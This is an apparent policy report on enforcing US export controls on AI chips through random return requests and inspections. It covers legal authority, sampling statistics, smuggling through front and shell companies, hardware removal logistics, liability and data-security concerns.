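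The Act also lets BIS attach conditions to export licences, as Burga notes, and these can bind the foreign recipient as well as the exporter. The January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the final recipient of the chips to screen its customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. BIS could similarly grant a licence only if the recipient promises to return any chip on request.

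BIS would need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for the registry's forms before it could penalise companies for not filling them in. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a demand for information unless the demand carries a valid OMB control number.

Some foreign owners already accept duties directly. To get a data centre approved, a company must sign a statement agreeing to keep records and let US officials inspect the site, according to the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile. A promise to send in individual chips would be a modest addition to these duties.

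For other buyers, the exporter could put the duty in the sales contract. Grunewald and Aird proposed a similar clause that would require buyers to get any necessary BIS licence before reselling chips. A buyer who ignored it would breach the contract as well as US law, and the seller could sue in an American or foreign court. Many companies already use such terms with their distributors.

A contract would depend on the seller to enforce it, and the seller may not want to sue a good customer. BIS could make the seller's own licences conditional on enforcement. Each reseller would also have to include the clause in its contract with the next buyer. BIS's 2025 guidance already suggests that customers promise to pass the export rules on to later buyers, but one careless or dishonest reseller that omits the clause is enough to leave later buyers unbound by it.

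An owner at the end of a broken chain has never agreed to return anything. The US maintains that its export law applies to the goods, whoever holds them. The November rule applies this principle to data centres that begin to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster points out that these data centres need a licence even if they had no part in the original sale.

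However, that duty arises because the owner has changed how the chips are used. An owner who keeps a chip running in its declared place has not exported, re-exported or transferred it. If BIS ordered this owner to post the chip to a US office, it would probably have to rely on its general power to take other necessary action, and the owner could dispute that. The reach of the November rule is already disputed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule "significant but contestable".

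BIS could refuse further exports to an owner who ignored a request, which would give a cloud company that wants next year's chips a strong reason to comply. The threat would have little effect on a shell company that has already made its only purchase.

Congress could clarify the matter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and legislators were negotiating in November over whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The committee's version (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad. The mechanism must help to verify whether anyone has diverted the chip.

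The bill would let Commerce choose "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as the mechanism. Rehman objects that periodic checks need not be random, so owners could have time to move the evidence. The quoted text does not mention return requests, though Commerce might argue that they count as a "physical security mechanism". According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills that would tighten chip sales to China and that committee members want in the defence package.

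### Host governments and customs

An on-site check requires US officials to enter a foreign company's premises, and China refused such visits until 1998. With a return request, the owner sends the chip to the officials by courier. The host government does not have to do anything, and neither CNAS nor Avellar and Grunewald include a step for asking its permission.

The host government could still object. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations lets a consulate take on functions beyond the usual ones unless local law forbids them or the host government objects, and inspecting privately owned chips would probably count as such a function. The government could also forbid local companies to comply. China has had rules since 2021 that allow it to do this when it considers a foreign law unjustified. A registry would include the H200s that BIS has licensed for Chinese buyers, so Beijing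 could block requests even to owners who had done nothing wrong.

BIS could therefore start the programme without formal consent in many countries, but it could not continue where the government was determined to stop it. BIS does have some leverage, since it warns in the November rule that countries tolerating evasion of the rule may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. A government might prefer to agree in advance, as some may already do when they give assurances for an approved data centre.

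*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes further and proposes a treaty with a shared chip registry and, later, random audits. Countries would have to meet international safety standards to import advanced chips. Such a treaty would settle the question of consent, but Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build.

Customs rules should cause little trouble if the chip stays in the same country. An embassy stands on the host country's territory, so a parcel sent there from within the country crosses no border. US rules define a transfer within a country as a change in the chip's end use or end user, and a short inspection arguably changes neither.

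The CNAS plan assumes about 30 inspection offices worldwide and budgets for shipping within a continent, so many parcels would have to cross a border. The owner would need to clear customs in two countries in each direction. The trip would also count as a re-export under US law, so an owner in the Philippines could need a BIS licence to send a chip to Singapore for a required inspection, and BIS would have to write an exemption. Customs delays could also make an honest owner miss a deadline of 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald's plan to use nearby embassies and consulates would avoid most of these problems, but BIS would have to provide secure storage and trained staff in more places.

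## How many chips to request, and from whom

BIS cannot inspect every chip in the registry, so it has to decide how many to request and how to divide the requests among owners. A few hundred requests a year would be enough to detect large-scale smuggling. Finding each small smuggler would take many more requests, or a different way of choosing which chips to request.

### The chance that every request misses

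Suppose the registry lists S chips and smugglers have diverted N of them. A random request then has a probability of N/S of naming a diverted chip and a probability of 1 − N/S of missing. The chance that n requests all miss is (1 − N/S)^n. The detection probability p is the chance of at least one hit:

p = 1 − (1 − N/S)^n

Rearranging with natural logarithms (ln) gives the number of requests needed for a chosen p:

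n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

In CNAS's example of 10,000 diverted chips among a million, each request has a 99 per cent chance of missing the diverted chips. A 90 per cent chance of picking at least one therefore requires ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229 requests. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 requests a year, or about 18 at each two-weekly draw.

If the stock grew to 10 million and 10,000 chips were still missing, each request would have a 99.9 per cent chance of selecting a chip that was not missing. BIS would need about 2,300 requests every six months, or 4,600 a year. CNAS rounds the two annual figures up to 500 and 5,000, which gives its rule that BIS should inspect 1 chip in every 2,000 each year.

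The share of the stock that BIS has to request depends on how many diverted chips it aims to detect, here 10,000, and not on the size of the stock. When the number of diverted chips, N, is small relative to the stock, S, ln(1 − N/S) is very close to −N/S. Since ln(0.1) is about −2.3, the formula for 90 per cent detection reduces to n ≈ 2.3 × S/N. Dividing by S gives the share to request, 2.3/N. With N at 10,000, that share is about 1 in 4,300 every six months, or 1 in 2,200 a year. To detect 1,000 diverted chips just as reliably, BIS would have to request about 1 in 220 a year, whether the stock was 1 million or 10 million.

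CNAS chose 10,000 because that is roughly the number of chips in a large AI training cluster, but Fist and Grunewald also wrote that smuggling should ideally be no more than tens or hundreds of chips a year. BIS would need to make about 46,000 requests a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting 100 diverted chips among a million. Their programme could therefore detect large-scale smuggling, but it couldn't confirm that smuggling had fallen to the level they wanted.

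The calculation also treats all 10,000 chips as missing from the first day of the six months. If smugglers instead took them at a steady rate, an average of 5,000 would be missing during that time, and 229 requests would have a 68 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. All 10,000 would still be missing in the following six months, and another 229 requests would raise the overall chance to 97 per cent.

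Smuggling is now probably so extensive that the 10,000-chip threshold matters less. If 140,000 registered chips were missing, which is Epoch AI's median estimate for half of 2025, a programme that requested 1 chip in 2,000 a year would request about 35 of them in six months. At that level, the requests would be less useful for alerting BIS to smuggling than for showing which companies had lost chips and whether the total was rising or falling.

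### When a diverted chip escapes notice

A request can name a diverted chip and still fail to expose it, because the owner may fetch the chip back in time or send in a convincing copy. The exposure rate, q, is the chance that BIS finds out a diverted or altered chip once it has requested it. Each request then has a probability of qN/S of exposing one, and the formula becomes:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qN/S)

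In the CNAS case, an exposure rate of 0.5 doubles the sample from 229 to about 459. At a rate of 0.1, BIS would need about 2,300 requests every six months. If BIS didn't know the rate was so low and made only 229 requests, it would have about a 20 per cent chance of exposing a diverted chip.

Extra requests can make up for a low exposure rate only if each chip has an independent chance of exposure. That would be roughly true if the outcome depended on a parcel's travel time or an inspector's attention on the day. But suppose smugglers have developed one method of copying chips, and there is an even chance that inspectors can recognise it. Inspectors would then catch either every copy or none, so 229 requests would have a 45 per cent chance of success, and no number of requests could raise it above 50 per cent. In this case, BIS would gain more from improving inspection than from requesting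 more chips.

### Catching a chip by what it has computed

Shavit had already derived a similar formula for the harder problem of finding a chip that had taken part in a forbidden training run. Such a chip may be where its owner declared it, so inspectors have to read its snapshots, which are fingerprints of its past work that it saved at random times.

Let C be the number of chips, H the number of operations in the training run, a the number of operations one chip performs in a day, and T the length of the run in days. The developer then needs H/(aT) chips. If each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, and inspectors take a new sample every M days, the number of chips in each sample is:

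s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fM)))] × M/T

This is the smuggling formula with C in place of S, H/(aT) in place of N, and 1 − e^(−fM) in place of the exposure rate. The term 1 − e^(−fM) is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot, which is 0.95 with one snapshot every ten days on average and a new sample every 30 days. The final factor, M/T, reduces the size of each sample when a run lasts for several inspection periods, because inspectors have several chances to catch it.

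Shavit calculated how many inspections would be needed for 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. That would take 232 inspectors examining 1,000 chips each a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

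For the same 10 million chips, the CNAS formula requires about 4,600 requests a year, one-fiftieth as many as Shavit's. Most of the difference comes from the size of the target. Shavit's training run would need only about 1,270 chips, so a random draw is about eight times less likely to hit one of them than one of the 10,000 in the CNAS case. Shavit also wanted a result within 30 days, about a sixth of the time that CNAS allowed. Together, these differences give a factor of 48, and allowing for the 5 per cent of chips with no snapshot raises it to about 50.

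The number of samples needed depends heavily on how large a training run inspectors want to catch. With 10 million H100s, Shavit's table gives 2.4 million samples a year for a run the size of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, but only about 6,000 for one roughly 400 times larger. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size, because snapshots from the first half of such a run don't prove a violation. The developer could still have stopped at the limit.

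Shavit also checked whether a developer could avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Even a run lasting 100 times as long reduced the detection probability by less than 5 per cent, because inspectors had more opportunities to sample each chip. Smuggling chips slowly also offers little protection, because a missing chip stays in the registry and can be selected in any later inspection.

### Clean results and failures

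Suppose BIS makes 229 requests and every chip passes. If 10,000 of the million registered chips were missing, and BIS would detect any missing chip it requested, all 229 would pass only one time in ten. CNAS calls this 90 per cent confidence that large-scale smuggling has not occurred. The probability that it has not occurred may not be 90 per cent, because that also depends on what BIS had reason to believe beforehand.

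Suppose, for simplicity, that either 10,000 chips are missing or none are. If BIS initially thought these equally likely, 229 clean results would reduce the probability of smuggling to 9 per cent. If it was already 90 per cent sure of smuggling, the same results would reduce the probability to 47 per cent. The second assumption is closer to the present situation, given the estimates of how many chips have reached China. After a clean half-year, BIS would therefore have good reason to suspect that its registry was incomplete or that its inspectors were failing to spot copies.

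Smaller amounts of smuggling would often go undetected. About half of six-month rounds would detect nothing if 3,000 chips were missing, and about four in five if 1,000 were missing.

When some chips fail, BIS can use the share of failures to estimate how many have been diverted. If 5 of 500 randomly requested chips are found to have been diverted, the best estimate is 1 per cent of the registry, or 10,000 of a million chips. With so few failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 3,000 to 23,000. BIS also has to divide this estimate by the exposure rate. If inspectors catch only half of the diverted chips they request, the best estimate becomes 20,000.

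Lawful chips can fail too, for instance because nobody reported a sale. Game theorists who study inspections distinguish these two kinds of error. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes models with one probability for a false alarm when somebody has obeyed the rules and another for missing a real violation. For chips, the second is 1 − q. If α is the chance that a lawful chip fails and d is the share of chips diverted, the share of requests that end in failure, F, is:

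F = qd + α(1 − d)

and the diverted share is therefore:

d = (F − α) / (q − α)

In the earlier example of 15 failures in 500 requests, F is 3 per cent. If α is 2 per cent and the exposure rate is perfect, the diverted share is about 1 per cent. If α is 2.5 per cent, the diverted share is half as large. A small error in the false-alarm rate can therefore make the estimate badly wrong, unless BIS finds out why each chip failed.

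### Front companies and shell companies

A sample large enough to detect smuggling somewhere in the world may still have little chance of catching a particular smuggler. If BIS requests 1 chip in 2,000 each year, an owner who has diverted k chips has a 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^k chance of being asked for at least one of them that year.

Grunewald and Aird described two ways to smuggle chips on a large scale, and this formula gives very different results for them. In the first, smugglers set up many shell companies in several countries and place small orders with Nvidia's distributors. Each shell might pose as an AI start-up, a trading firm or a biotech company, and would buy about 100 chips a year, though Grunewald and Aird thought anything from 10 to 1,000 plausible. If a shell diverts all 100, BIS has about a 5 per cent chance of requesting any of them within a year.

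The second method uses a front company, which, unlike a shell, does some real business. The cloud company that buys 8,000 chips a year and diverts 80 per cent of them is an example, ordering in bulk from Nvidia or a server builder. Grunewald and Aird expected a front to keep some chips because an empty data centre would use suspiciously little power and need no repairs. If the company has diverted 6,400 chips, the chance that at least one of them is requested within a year is about 96 per cent. The first such request would come after about four months on average.

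These front and shell companies would usually belong to larger operations. Grunewald and Aird estimated that a network of shells could smuggle about 1,500 chips in 2025 (range 10 to 190,000), and that fronts could smuggle about 14,000 (range 900 to 210,000). At 1 request per 2,000 chips, BIS would have a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,500 within a year, and would almost certainly find at least one of the 14,000.

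Random requests would therefore mainly threaten the use of fronts, which is the cheaper method for smugglers. Grunewald and Aird estimated that buying through shells would add 25 per cent to the cost of each chip, against about 3 per cent for buying through fronts. Both estimates are very uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, a programme that only pushed smugglers from fronts to shells would still make smuggled chips more expensive and force smugglers to manage many more companies.

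The biggest recent cases look more like the front-company method, on a larger scale than Grunewald and Aird had in mind. If the roughly 50,000 chips unaccounted for at Megaspeed were all in a registry and had gone to China, BIS would select about one of them in each two-weekly draw. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, describes a separate March 2026 indictment over a front company based in Thailand, and says front companies and foreign intermediaries are common in recent prosecutions.

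### Dividing the requests

If every chip is equally likely to be requested, an owner with 24,000 chips can expect 240 times as many requests as one with 100. This is sensible if BIS mainly cares about the total number of chips that reach China, but small owners may go for years without a request.

BIS could instead weight the draw towards owners or places that seem risky. CNAS suggested more inspections for buyers with a higher smuggling risk and fewer for trusted firms, such as established cloud companies. In later comments on export policy, CNAS (2024) called for new country groups based on the risk of chip diversion, which BIS could use for part of the weighting. A third approach is to request chips from every owner, whatever its size, at least once a year.

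A hypothetical registry shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 40 large, well-vetted companies own 24,000 chips each and 400 small companies own 100 each, for a total of 1 million chips. BIS makes 500 requests a year and detects every diverted chip it requests. One small company is a shell that has diverted all its chips, and one large company has secretly sold 6,400 of its 24,000.

| How BIS divides 500 requests | Chance of catching the shell within a year | Chance of catching the large company within a year |
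|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every chip | 5% | 96% |
| Weighted: 200 to small owners, 300 to large ones | 39% | 86% |
| One for each owner, the other 60 at random | 100% | 50% |

The number of requests needed to catch an owner depends on the share of its chips that it has diverted. One request is enough to catch the shell, which has none of its chips. The large company still has 73 per cent of its chips, so it can probably answer one request honestly. Two requests have a 96 per cent chance of catching a front that has diverted 80 per cent. If an owner has diverted only 10 per cent, it takes 22 requests to have a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

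Requesting a minimum number of chips from every owner would force smugglers to keep many real chips for each one they divert. Those chips could earn some money from genuine customers, but the smugglers would have to buy and house them. Shell companies would lose their main advantage, which is that they need no premises or customers.

This approach requires more requests as the number of owners grows. BIS would need to know how many owners there are, which it can't without a registry. If there were 5,000 small owners instead of 400, one request each would take ten times the annual budget in the example. In that case, BIS could apply the minimum only to new companies or those in high-risk countries.

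Weighting by risk would be a reasonable compromise, but it depends on BIS judging the risks correctly. In the example, the large company's chance of escape rises from about 4 to 14 per cent because BIS considers it trustworthy. Baker describes a similar practice in nuclear inspection. Once the IAEA is confident a country has no secret nuclear facilities, it accepts a lower detection probability at the declared ones, visits less often and analyses fewer samples. In the CNAS case, lowering the detection probability from 90 to 50 per cent would reduce the sample from 229 chips to 69.

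The IAEA reasons that diverted nuclear material is less dangerous in a country that has nowhere to process it. Any cloud company that wants to divert chips can find buyers in China, so BIS would need a different reason to relax its checks. It could consider the company's ownership, customers and record of answering earlier requests. It should still send some requests to companies it trusts, so that it can discover if it was wrong to trust one.

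Private auditors could visit larger sites more often. Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that, if they did, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. Each inspection visit can cover a whole data centre, so this number can't be compared directly with a number of return requests. As with an equal draw, auditors could reach the 95 per cent target while rarely visiting small sites, because most chips are at large ones.

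Unequal sampling also makes the results harder to interpret, because BIS would have to calculate the diverted share separately for each group and then add up the chips. Suppose 20 of the 200 requests to small owners expose diverted chips, and all 300 requests to large owners come back clean. Small owners have 40,000 chips in total, so a tenth of them diverted would suggest 4,000 chips. Dividing 20 by all 500 requests would overstate this tenfold, giving 4 per cent of the registry, or 40,000 chips.

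### An exemption for eight chips or fewer

CNAS suggested exempting small purchases, perhaps of eight chips or fewer (a standard Nvidia server holds eight H100s), as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. Universities and small firms would then not have to send in a chip when they have no spares.

If every chip were equally likely to be chosen, owners with only a few chips would rarely get a request. At 1 request per 2,000 chips a year, an owner with eight chips could expect one every 250 years. If such owners had 1 per cent of all the chips, exempting them would cut BIS's 500 requests a year by about 5.

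The exemption would, however, let smugglers buy chips that could never be drawn for inspection. Buying 10,000 chips in lots of eight would take 1,250 purchases, and one company could make them all if the exemption applied to each purchase separately. BIS could prevent this by counting all of an owner's purchases together, but smugglers could then use 1,250 shell companies. At Burga's figure of a few thousand dollars per shell, this would add roughly $500 to the cost of each chip, or about 2 per cent of the price of an H100. Placing so many orders without alerting distributors would probably be a greater obstacle than the money.

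A larger exemption would be far more dangerous. Under the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025 that the Trump administration later dropped, companies in many countries could each have received up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Six shell companies could have bought 10,000 chips a year between them. Burga expected this exemption to be the weakest part of the controls, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also identified it as a remaining loophole.

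Exempting small owners makes more sense if BIS makes at least one request a year to each owner, because most requests would then go to small owners. BIS could excuse them from the annual minimum but keep their chips in the registry and the random draw. Baker notes that countries that accept the IAEA's stronger nuclear inspection rules must report amounts of nuclear material that used to be small enough to be exempt.

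### How a smuggler would respond

Smugglers would learn how BIS chooses its requests and adapt. The standard game theory model for this is the inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who would profit from breaking a rule. In the simplest version in *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), a violator gains 2 if not inspected and loses 1 if inspected. If obeying the rule brings neither gain nor loss, a violator does better on average than someone who obeys as long as the chance of inspection is below two-thirds. The equilibrium is typically for both sides to choose at random, since either could exploit a predictable opponent.

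The chance of detection also determines how large a penalty has to be. A shell company that diverts 100 chips has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed by a request within a year. Its owners would be deterred only if they stood to lose nearly 20 times as much if BIS caught them as they would gain if it didn't. For the front with 6,400 diverted chips, a loss of about 4 per cent of the profit would be enough. The shell itself has almost nothing to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on the people behind it.

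If every chip were equally likely to be selected, smugglers could not reduce the chance of detection by splitting their chips among more companies. With 10,000 chips diverted from a registry of a million, 500 requests a year would have a 99 per cent chance of selecting at least one diverted chip, whether the chips belonged to two fronts or a hundred shells. Shavit considered a similar tactic, in which several owners each contribute a few chips to a forbidden training run, and proposed sampling all owners as though they were one. But splitting would limit how much of the operation each detection exposed. With a hundred shells, BIS would expose about five in a year, and the other 95 could continue unless investigators traced the connections between them.

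Under a weighted draw, smugglers would try to move into a group that receives fewer requests. They might buy an established cloud company with a good record, or set up shells in countries that BIS considers safe. A pilot confined to a few high-risk countries would make this easy, because BIS would request no chips anywhere else. BIS could limit the problem by setting a minimum request rate for every group and changing the weights as it learned where chips were going missing.

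BIS does not need to keep the rates secret. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover, when the inspected party can count the visits. If the inspector can commit in advance to a random strategy, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. BIS could make a similar commitment by publishing the rate for each group, while keeping secret which chips it will inspect until the draw.

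Making exactly one request to each owner every year has a weakness because of the condition "as long as inspections remain". In the invented registry, a small company that answered its request in January could then divert all 100 of its chips, and the 60 random requests would give BIS less than a 1 per cent chance of noticing before the end of the year.

BIS could avoid this by giving each small owner a 1 in 26 chance of a request at every two-weekly draw, regardless of whether it had recently answered one. Owners would still receive one request a year on average, but they would never know that they were safe from the next draw. However, some would receive none in a given year, so the chance of catching a shell that had diverted all its chips at the start of the year would fall from 100 to 64 per cent. A shell that closed after three months would have only about a 21 per cent chance of receiving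 a request first, so BIS would do better to concentrate requests in the first weeks after a new company's purchase.

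## Removing, replacing and returning the hardware

BIS would ask for one chip by its serial number, but an owner can only send a part that a technician can detach from the machine. That part is a single card in some servers, but in Nvidia's newest systems it is a liquid-cooled tray holding several processors. Shipping such a tray is very different from sending the parcel CNAS envisioned in 2023.

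### What the technician takes out

Plug-in cards are the easiest to remove. Nvidia sells versions of the H100 and H200 as plug-in cards for general-purpose servers. The *ThinkSystem SR650 Maintenance Manual*, for an older Lenovo server, describes typical steps. A technician disconnects the card's power cable, takes the card out of its holder and packs it for return.

Large AI data centres mostly use another version of these chips, a module that shares a board with seven others. Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* says that only a trained technician should remove one, and that the job requires two people and a lifting device that can support up to 181 kg. According to Lenovo, they must switch off the server, disconnect all its external cables, and take out the power supplies and fans before they can reach the chip. They also need a torque screwdriver and a special jig.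 Dell's procedure for an eight-chip server is similar, and may involve taking the whole machine out of its rack. The chip comes out attached to a heat sink. Lenovo treats the two as one part and forbids separating them, but the module is still small enough to post.

Liquid cooling makes replacing a GPU more specialised. For one liquid-cooled server, Lenovo's *Rear H100/H200 GPU replacement (trained technician only)* restricts the job to technicians certified by the company's service arm. They need a special kit for the cooling loop, and Lenovo advises customers to keep this kit on site. An owner with neither the kit nor a certified technician would have to wait for both.

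CNAS expected data centres to use their existing repair routines, but these don't always remove chips one at a time. When an A100 board fails, Dell sends a new board with eight chips already attached and tells technicians not to remove any of them. Replacing a board would also change eight registry entries at once. Boards are much harder to post than chips. Lenovo's *Remove the H100/H200 GPU complex*, which covers removal of the whole assembly, carries a lifting caution for loads of 18 to 55 kg.

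A full GB200 rack is a rack-scale system that links 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Its 18 liquid-cooled computing trays each hold four Blackwell chips and two general-purpose processors on shared circuit boards. Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* has instructions for replacing power supplies, the module that manages them, and cache drives, but not for removing a computing tray or a single chip. The owner would probably have to call in Nvidia or a qualified contractor to remove either.

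BIS could ask for the whole tray and examine four chips at once. Those four would usually have been together since they left the factory, so checking all of them would reveal little more than checking one about whether the owner had diverted other chips. The tray would also have to travel as freight, and the owner would lose the use of all the tray's processors while it was away.

The 2023 plan therefore still works for plug-in cards and, with more labour, for eight-chip boards, including those that carry the H200s now licensed for China. For rack-scale systems, BIS would do better to send an inspector. Most are in large data centres, where one visit can cover thousands of chips. But BIS would have to pay for travel and get the host government's permission, both of which return requests were meant to avoid.

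### Stopping a working server

Removing a chip to meet a return request interrupts a server that is running normally, and on an eight-chip board it also stops the other seven chips. Replacing a failed chip is less disruptive because its server has usually stopped doing useful work already.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes Delta, a university computing system in Illinois with 1,056 A100 and H100 chips. Before taking a server out of service, Delta's operators "drain" it, which means they let current jobs finish without starting new ones. The longest 1 per cent of jobs on Delta ran for about two days. After one fault, 23 hours passed between the start of draining and the end of the reboot. An owner facing a deadline of 24 to 48 hours might therefore have to cancel a job and lose any unsaved work.

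The total loss of computing time depends mainly on whether the owner has a spare chip. If each swap keeps an eight-chip server off for four hours, an owner with a spare loses 64 chip-hours by swapping once to send the chip away and again to put it back. If there is no spare and the server stands idle for a week, the loss is 1,344 chip-hours. A company with 100 chips would lose about 8 per cent of its computing capacity for that week.

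Large owners need spares anyway, because one failed server can halt a training job that depends on every chip. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 608 H100s, with each failure taking 2.2 hours to repair, and found that the operator needed 31 spare chips, or 5 per cent, to keep the job running 99.9 per cent of the time. If BIS drew 1 chip in 2,000, a cloud company with 24,000 chips would expect 12 requests a year, which it could cover with a fraction of a 5 per cent reserve.

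### How the work compares with ordinary repairs

CNAS argued that inspections would add little to the work of replacing failed chips, estimating 10 to 100 ordinary replacements for every inspection. Later data support the argument but give a lower ratio of about nine to one.

| Reason for removing a chip | Share of chips a year | Chips in every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, CNAS's main estimate | 5% | 100 |
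| Failure, CNAS's most optimistic case | 0.67% | 13 |
| Replacement, as recorded on Delta | 0.45% | 9 |
| Return request under the CNAS plan | 0.05% | 1 |

No public failure rates existed for controlled AI chips in data centres in 2023, so CNAS started from Nvidia's specification for the A100, which implied that 0.92 per cent would fail each year. The chips in Titan, a US government supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, had lasted about three years on average, against the 16 years specified. CNAS therefore assumed that A100s in heavy use would also fail about five times as often as specified, which gave an annual failure rate of roughly 5 per cent.

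Titan was probably unrepresentative. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses the same data, notes that some of Titan's chips failed much earlier than expected and that replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer. The factor of five may therefore partly reflect one unreliable batch of hardware.

Avellar and Grunewald use the newer figure, from Delta, to argue that return requests would be only a small burden. Operators there replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.36 and 0.82 per cent a year. Because there were only six replacements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the combined rate is wide, from about 3 to 20 chips in every 2,000 each year.

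The rate could also be higher elsewhere. The six replacements exclude the months of testing before Delta opened, when its operators replaced a good deal of faulty hardware. After it opened, the chips were in use only about half the time. The H100s were also a special version, built into a module with a general-purpose processor. Commercial clusters may have much higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month reported by IBM for its AI systems. However, IBM's figure covers hardware failures in general, many of which would not require a new AI chip.

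If a large owner replaces nine chips during repairs for every one that is inspected, inspections still add a modest amount of work. An inspected chip that comes back needs two swaps, one to remove it and one to reinstall it, so the owner would make two extra swaps for every nine repairs.

Small owners could face a much heavier burden if BIS requested at least one chip from each of them every year. At Delta's rate, a company with 100 chips would replace a failed chip about every two years, but it would have to remove a working one every year, perhaps without its own technician or a spare.

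### The replacement stock

For such owners, CNAS proposed that BIS keep 100 chips to lend out during inspections. It based the number on a future programme with 5,000 inspections a year, or about 192 in each draw, held every two weeks. A hundred chips could replace roughly half of these, and CNAS assumed that the other owners would have their own spares. At 500 inspections a year, each draw would select only about 19, so 100 chips would be more than enough.

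At 5,000 inspections a year, each loan chip would have to be ready for its next borrower about every two weeks. If inspectors returned the owner's chip within the promised day or two and shipping took two days each way, the owner's chip would be away for five or six days. The loan would last longer because the owner would also have to schedule the second swap and send the loan chip back. Two weeks is feasible but leaves little room for customs delays or a busy technician.

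Having the right model in the right place would be harder. CNAS proposes stocking models in proportion to their use, but an H100 card cannot replace an H100 module, and neither fits a server built for Blackwell chips. If BIS divided 100 chips among 30 offices, each would have about three. A central store could hold a better selection, but a chip sent from there might arrive after the owner had shipped the original. BIS could not send it earlier without revealing that a request was coming.

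The manufacturer would also have to agree. Nvidia tells owners of its DGX H100 and H200 servers to use only replacement parts supplied by Nvidia. A chip lent by the government could give Nvidia a reason to refuse support if the server later broke. BIS could avoid this by having Nvidia and the server makers stock and ship the replacements, which would also make it easier to match the model and firmware.

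BIS would have to guard against borrowers smuggling the loan chips. A shell company with no server could accept a loan chip and disappear. BIS could require a deposit, or release the loan chip only once a carrier had collected the requested chip. The second method would suit most owners, because the server has to be off for the removal anyway.

### Who pays for a damaged chip

Handling during an inspection could break even a chip that passes. Static electricity can destroy it, and a technician can damage the connectors by tightening the screws unevenly. Poor reinstallation can also cause problems later. Cui and colleagues describe an error in which a server loses contact with a chip, often because of a loose connection to the board.

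Neither CNAS nor Avellar and Grunewald address liability for such damage. An owner would have difficulty suing the US government for it. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the usual basis for negligence claims against the government, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, where almost all the inspections would take place. The carrier's insurance might cover an accident in transit, but not a mistake by embassy staff or the income a cloud company lost while its server was down.

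BIS could promise to replace any chip damaged between collection and return, and to pay a fixed sum for each day a chip is late. It would need some protection against owners who send in failing chips hoping to get new ones. Standard health tests before removal and after reinstallation would help, though a dishonest owner could falsify the first. At 500 inspections a year, BIS could probably afford to accept most claims and investigate only owners who make them repeatedly.

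Compensating owners fairly for downtime would be harder, because an hour of lost computing costs a company far more in the middle of a large training run than on a quiet weekend. A fixed payment per chip-hour would undercompensate some owners, but BIS could pay it without examining their accounts. Letting owners request a different inspection date would be fairer still, but smugglers would request one too.

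### Data and trade secrets

Removing a single card or module poses little risk of exposing customers' data or part of a valuable AI model. The technician has to switch off the server to remove the chip, and the large memory beside the processor loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The hardware then holds mainly firmware, the chip's identity and some records of past faults.

A whole server or tray contains drives. Shavit suggested removing storage and other sensitive components before transporting hardware to an inspection site. Owners can do much of this themselves. Nvidia gives instructions for replacing the cache and boot drives of its DGX H100. The GB200 manual covers only cache drives, so an owner would need a technician or reliable encryption to protect data stored elsewhere in a tray.

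Removing storage is cheap and doesn't hinder inspectors, who only need to identify the chip. BIS should still specify which parts an owner may remove. Otherwise a smuggler could strip a tray until little was left to check, and claim the parts were removed to protect data.

Inspectors could learn some things from the hardware itself, such as which firmware the owner runs or how heavily the chip has been used. This would rarely do serious harm to a company running standard Nvidia products. An inspector walking through the data centre would see far more, including the layout, the network and the number of racks.

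### Trusting a chip that comes back

Owners have better reason to worry about what a US agency might add to a chip. An AI chip usually has direct access to its server's memory, so altered firmware or a hidden component could be used to steal data or sabotage work. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing surveillance implants and sending it on. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Even foreign owners who had not smuggled chips might refuse one that had spent two nights in a US embassy.

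Some methods for detecting tampering by owners could also reassure owners that their chips were not altered while they were away. Shavit suggested tamper-evident packaging, which would make physical attacks on a chip easier to spot. An owner could photograph the module and add its own seals before sending it, then check them when the module came back. Attestation could show that the returned chip had the right identity and was running manufacturer-approved firmware. It could not rule out an added component, and it would not satisfy an owner who also distrusted the manufacturer.

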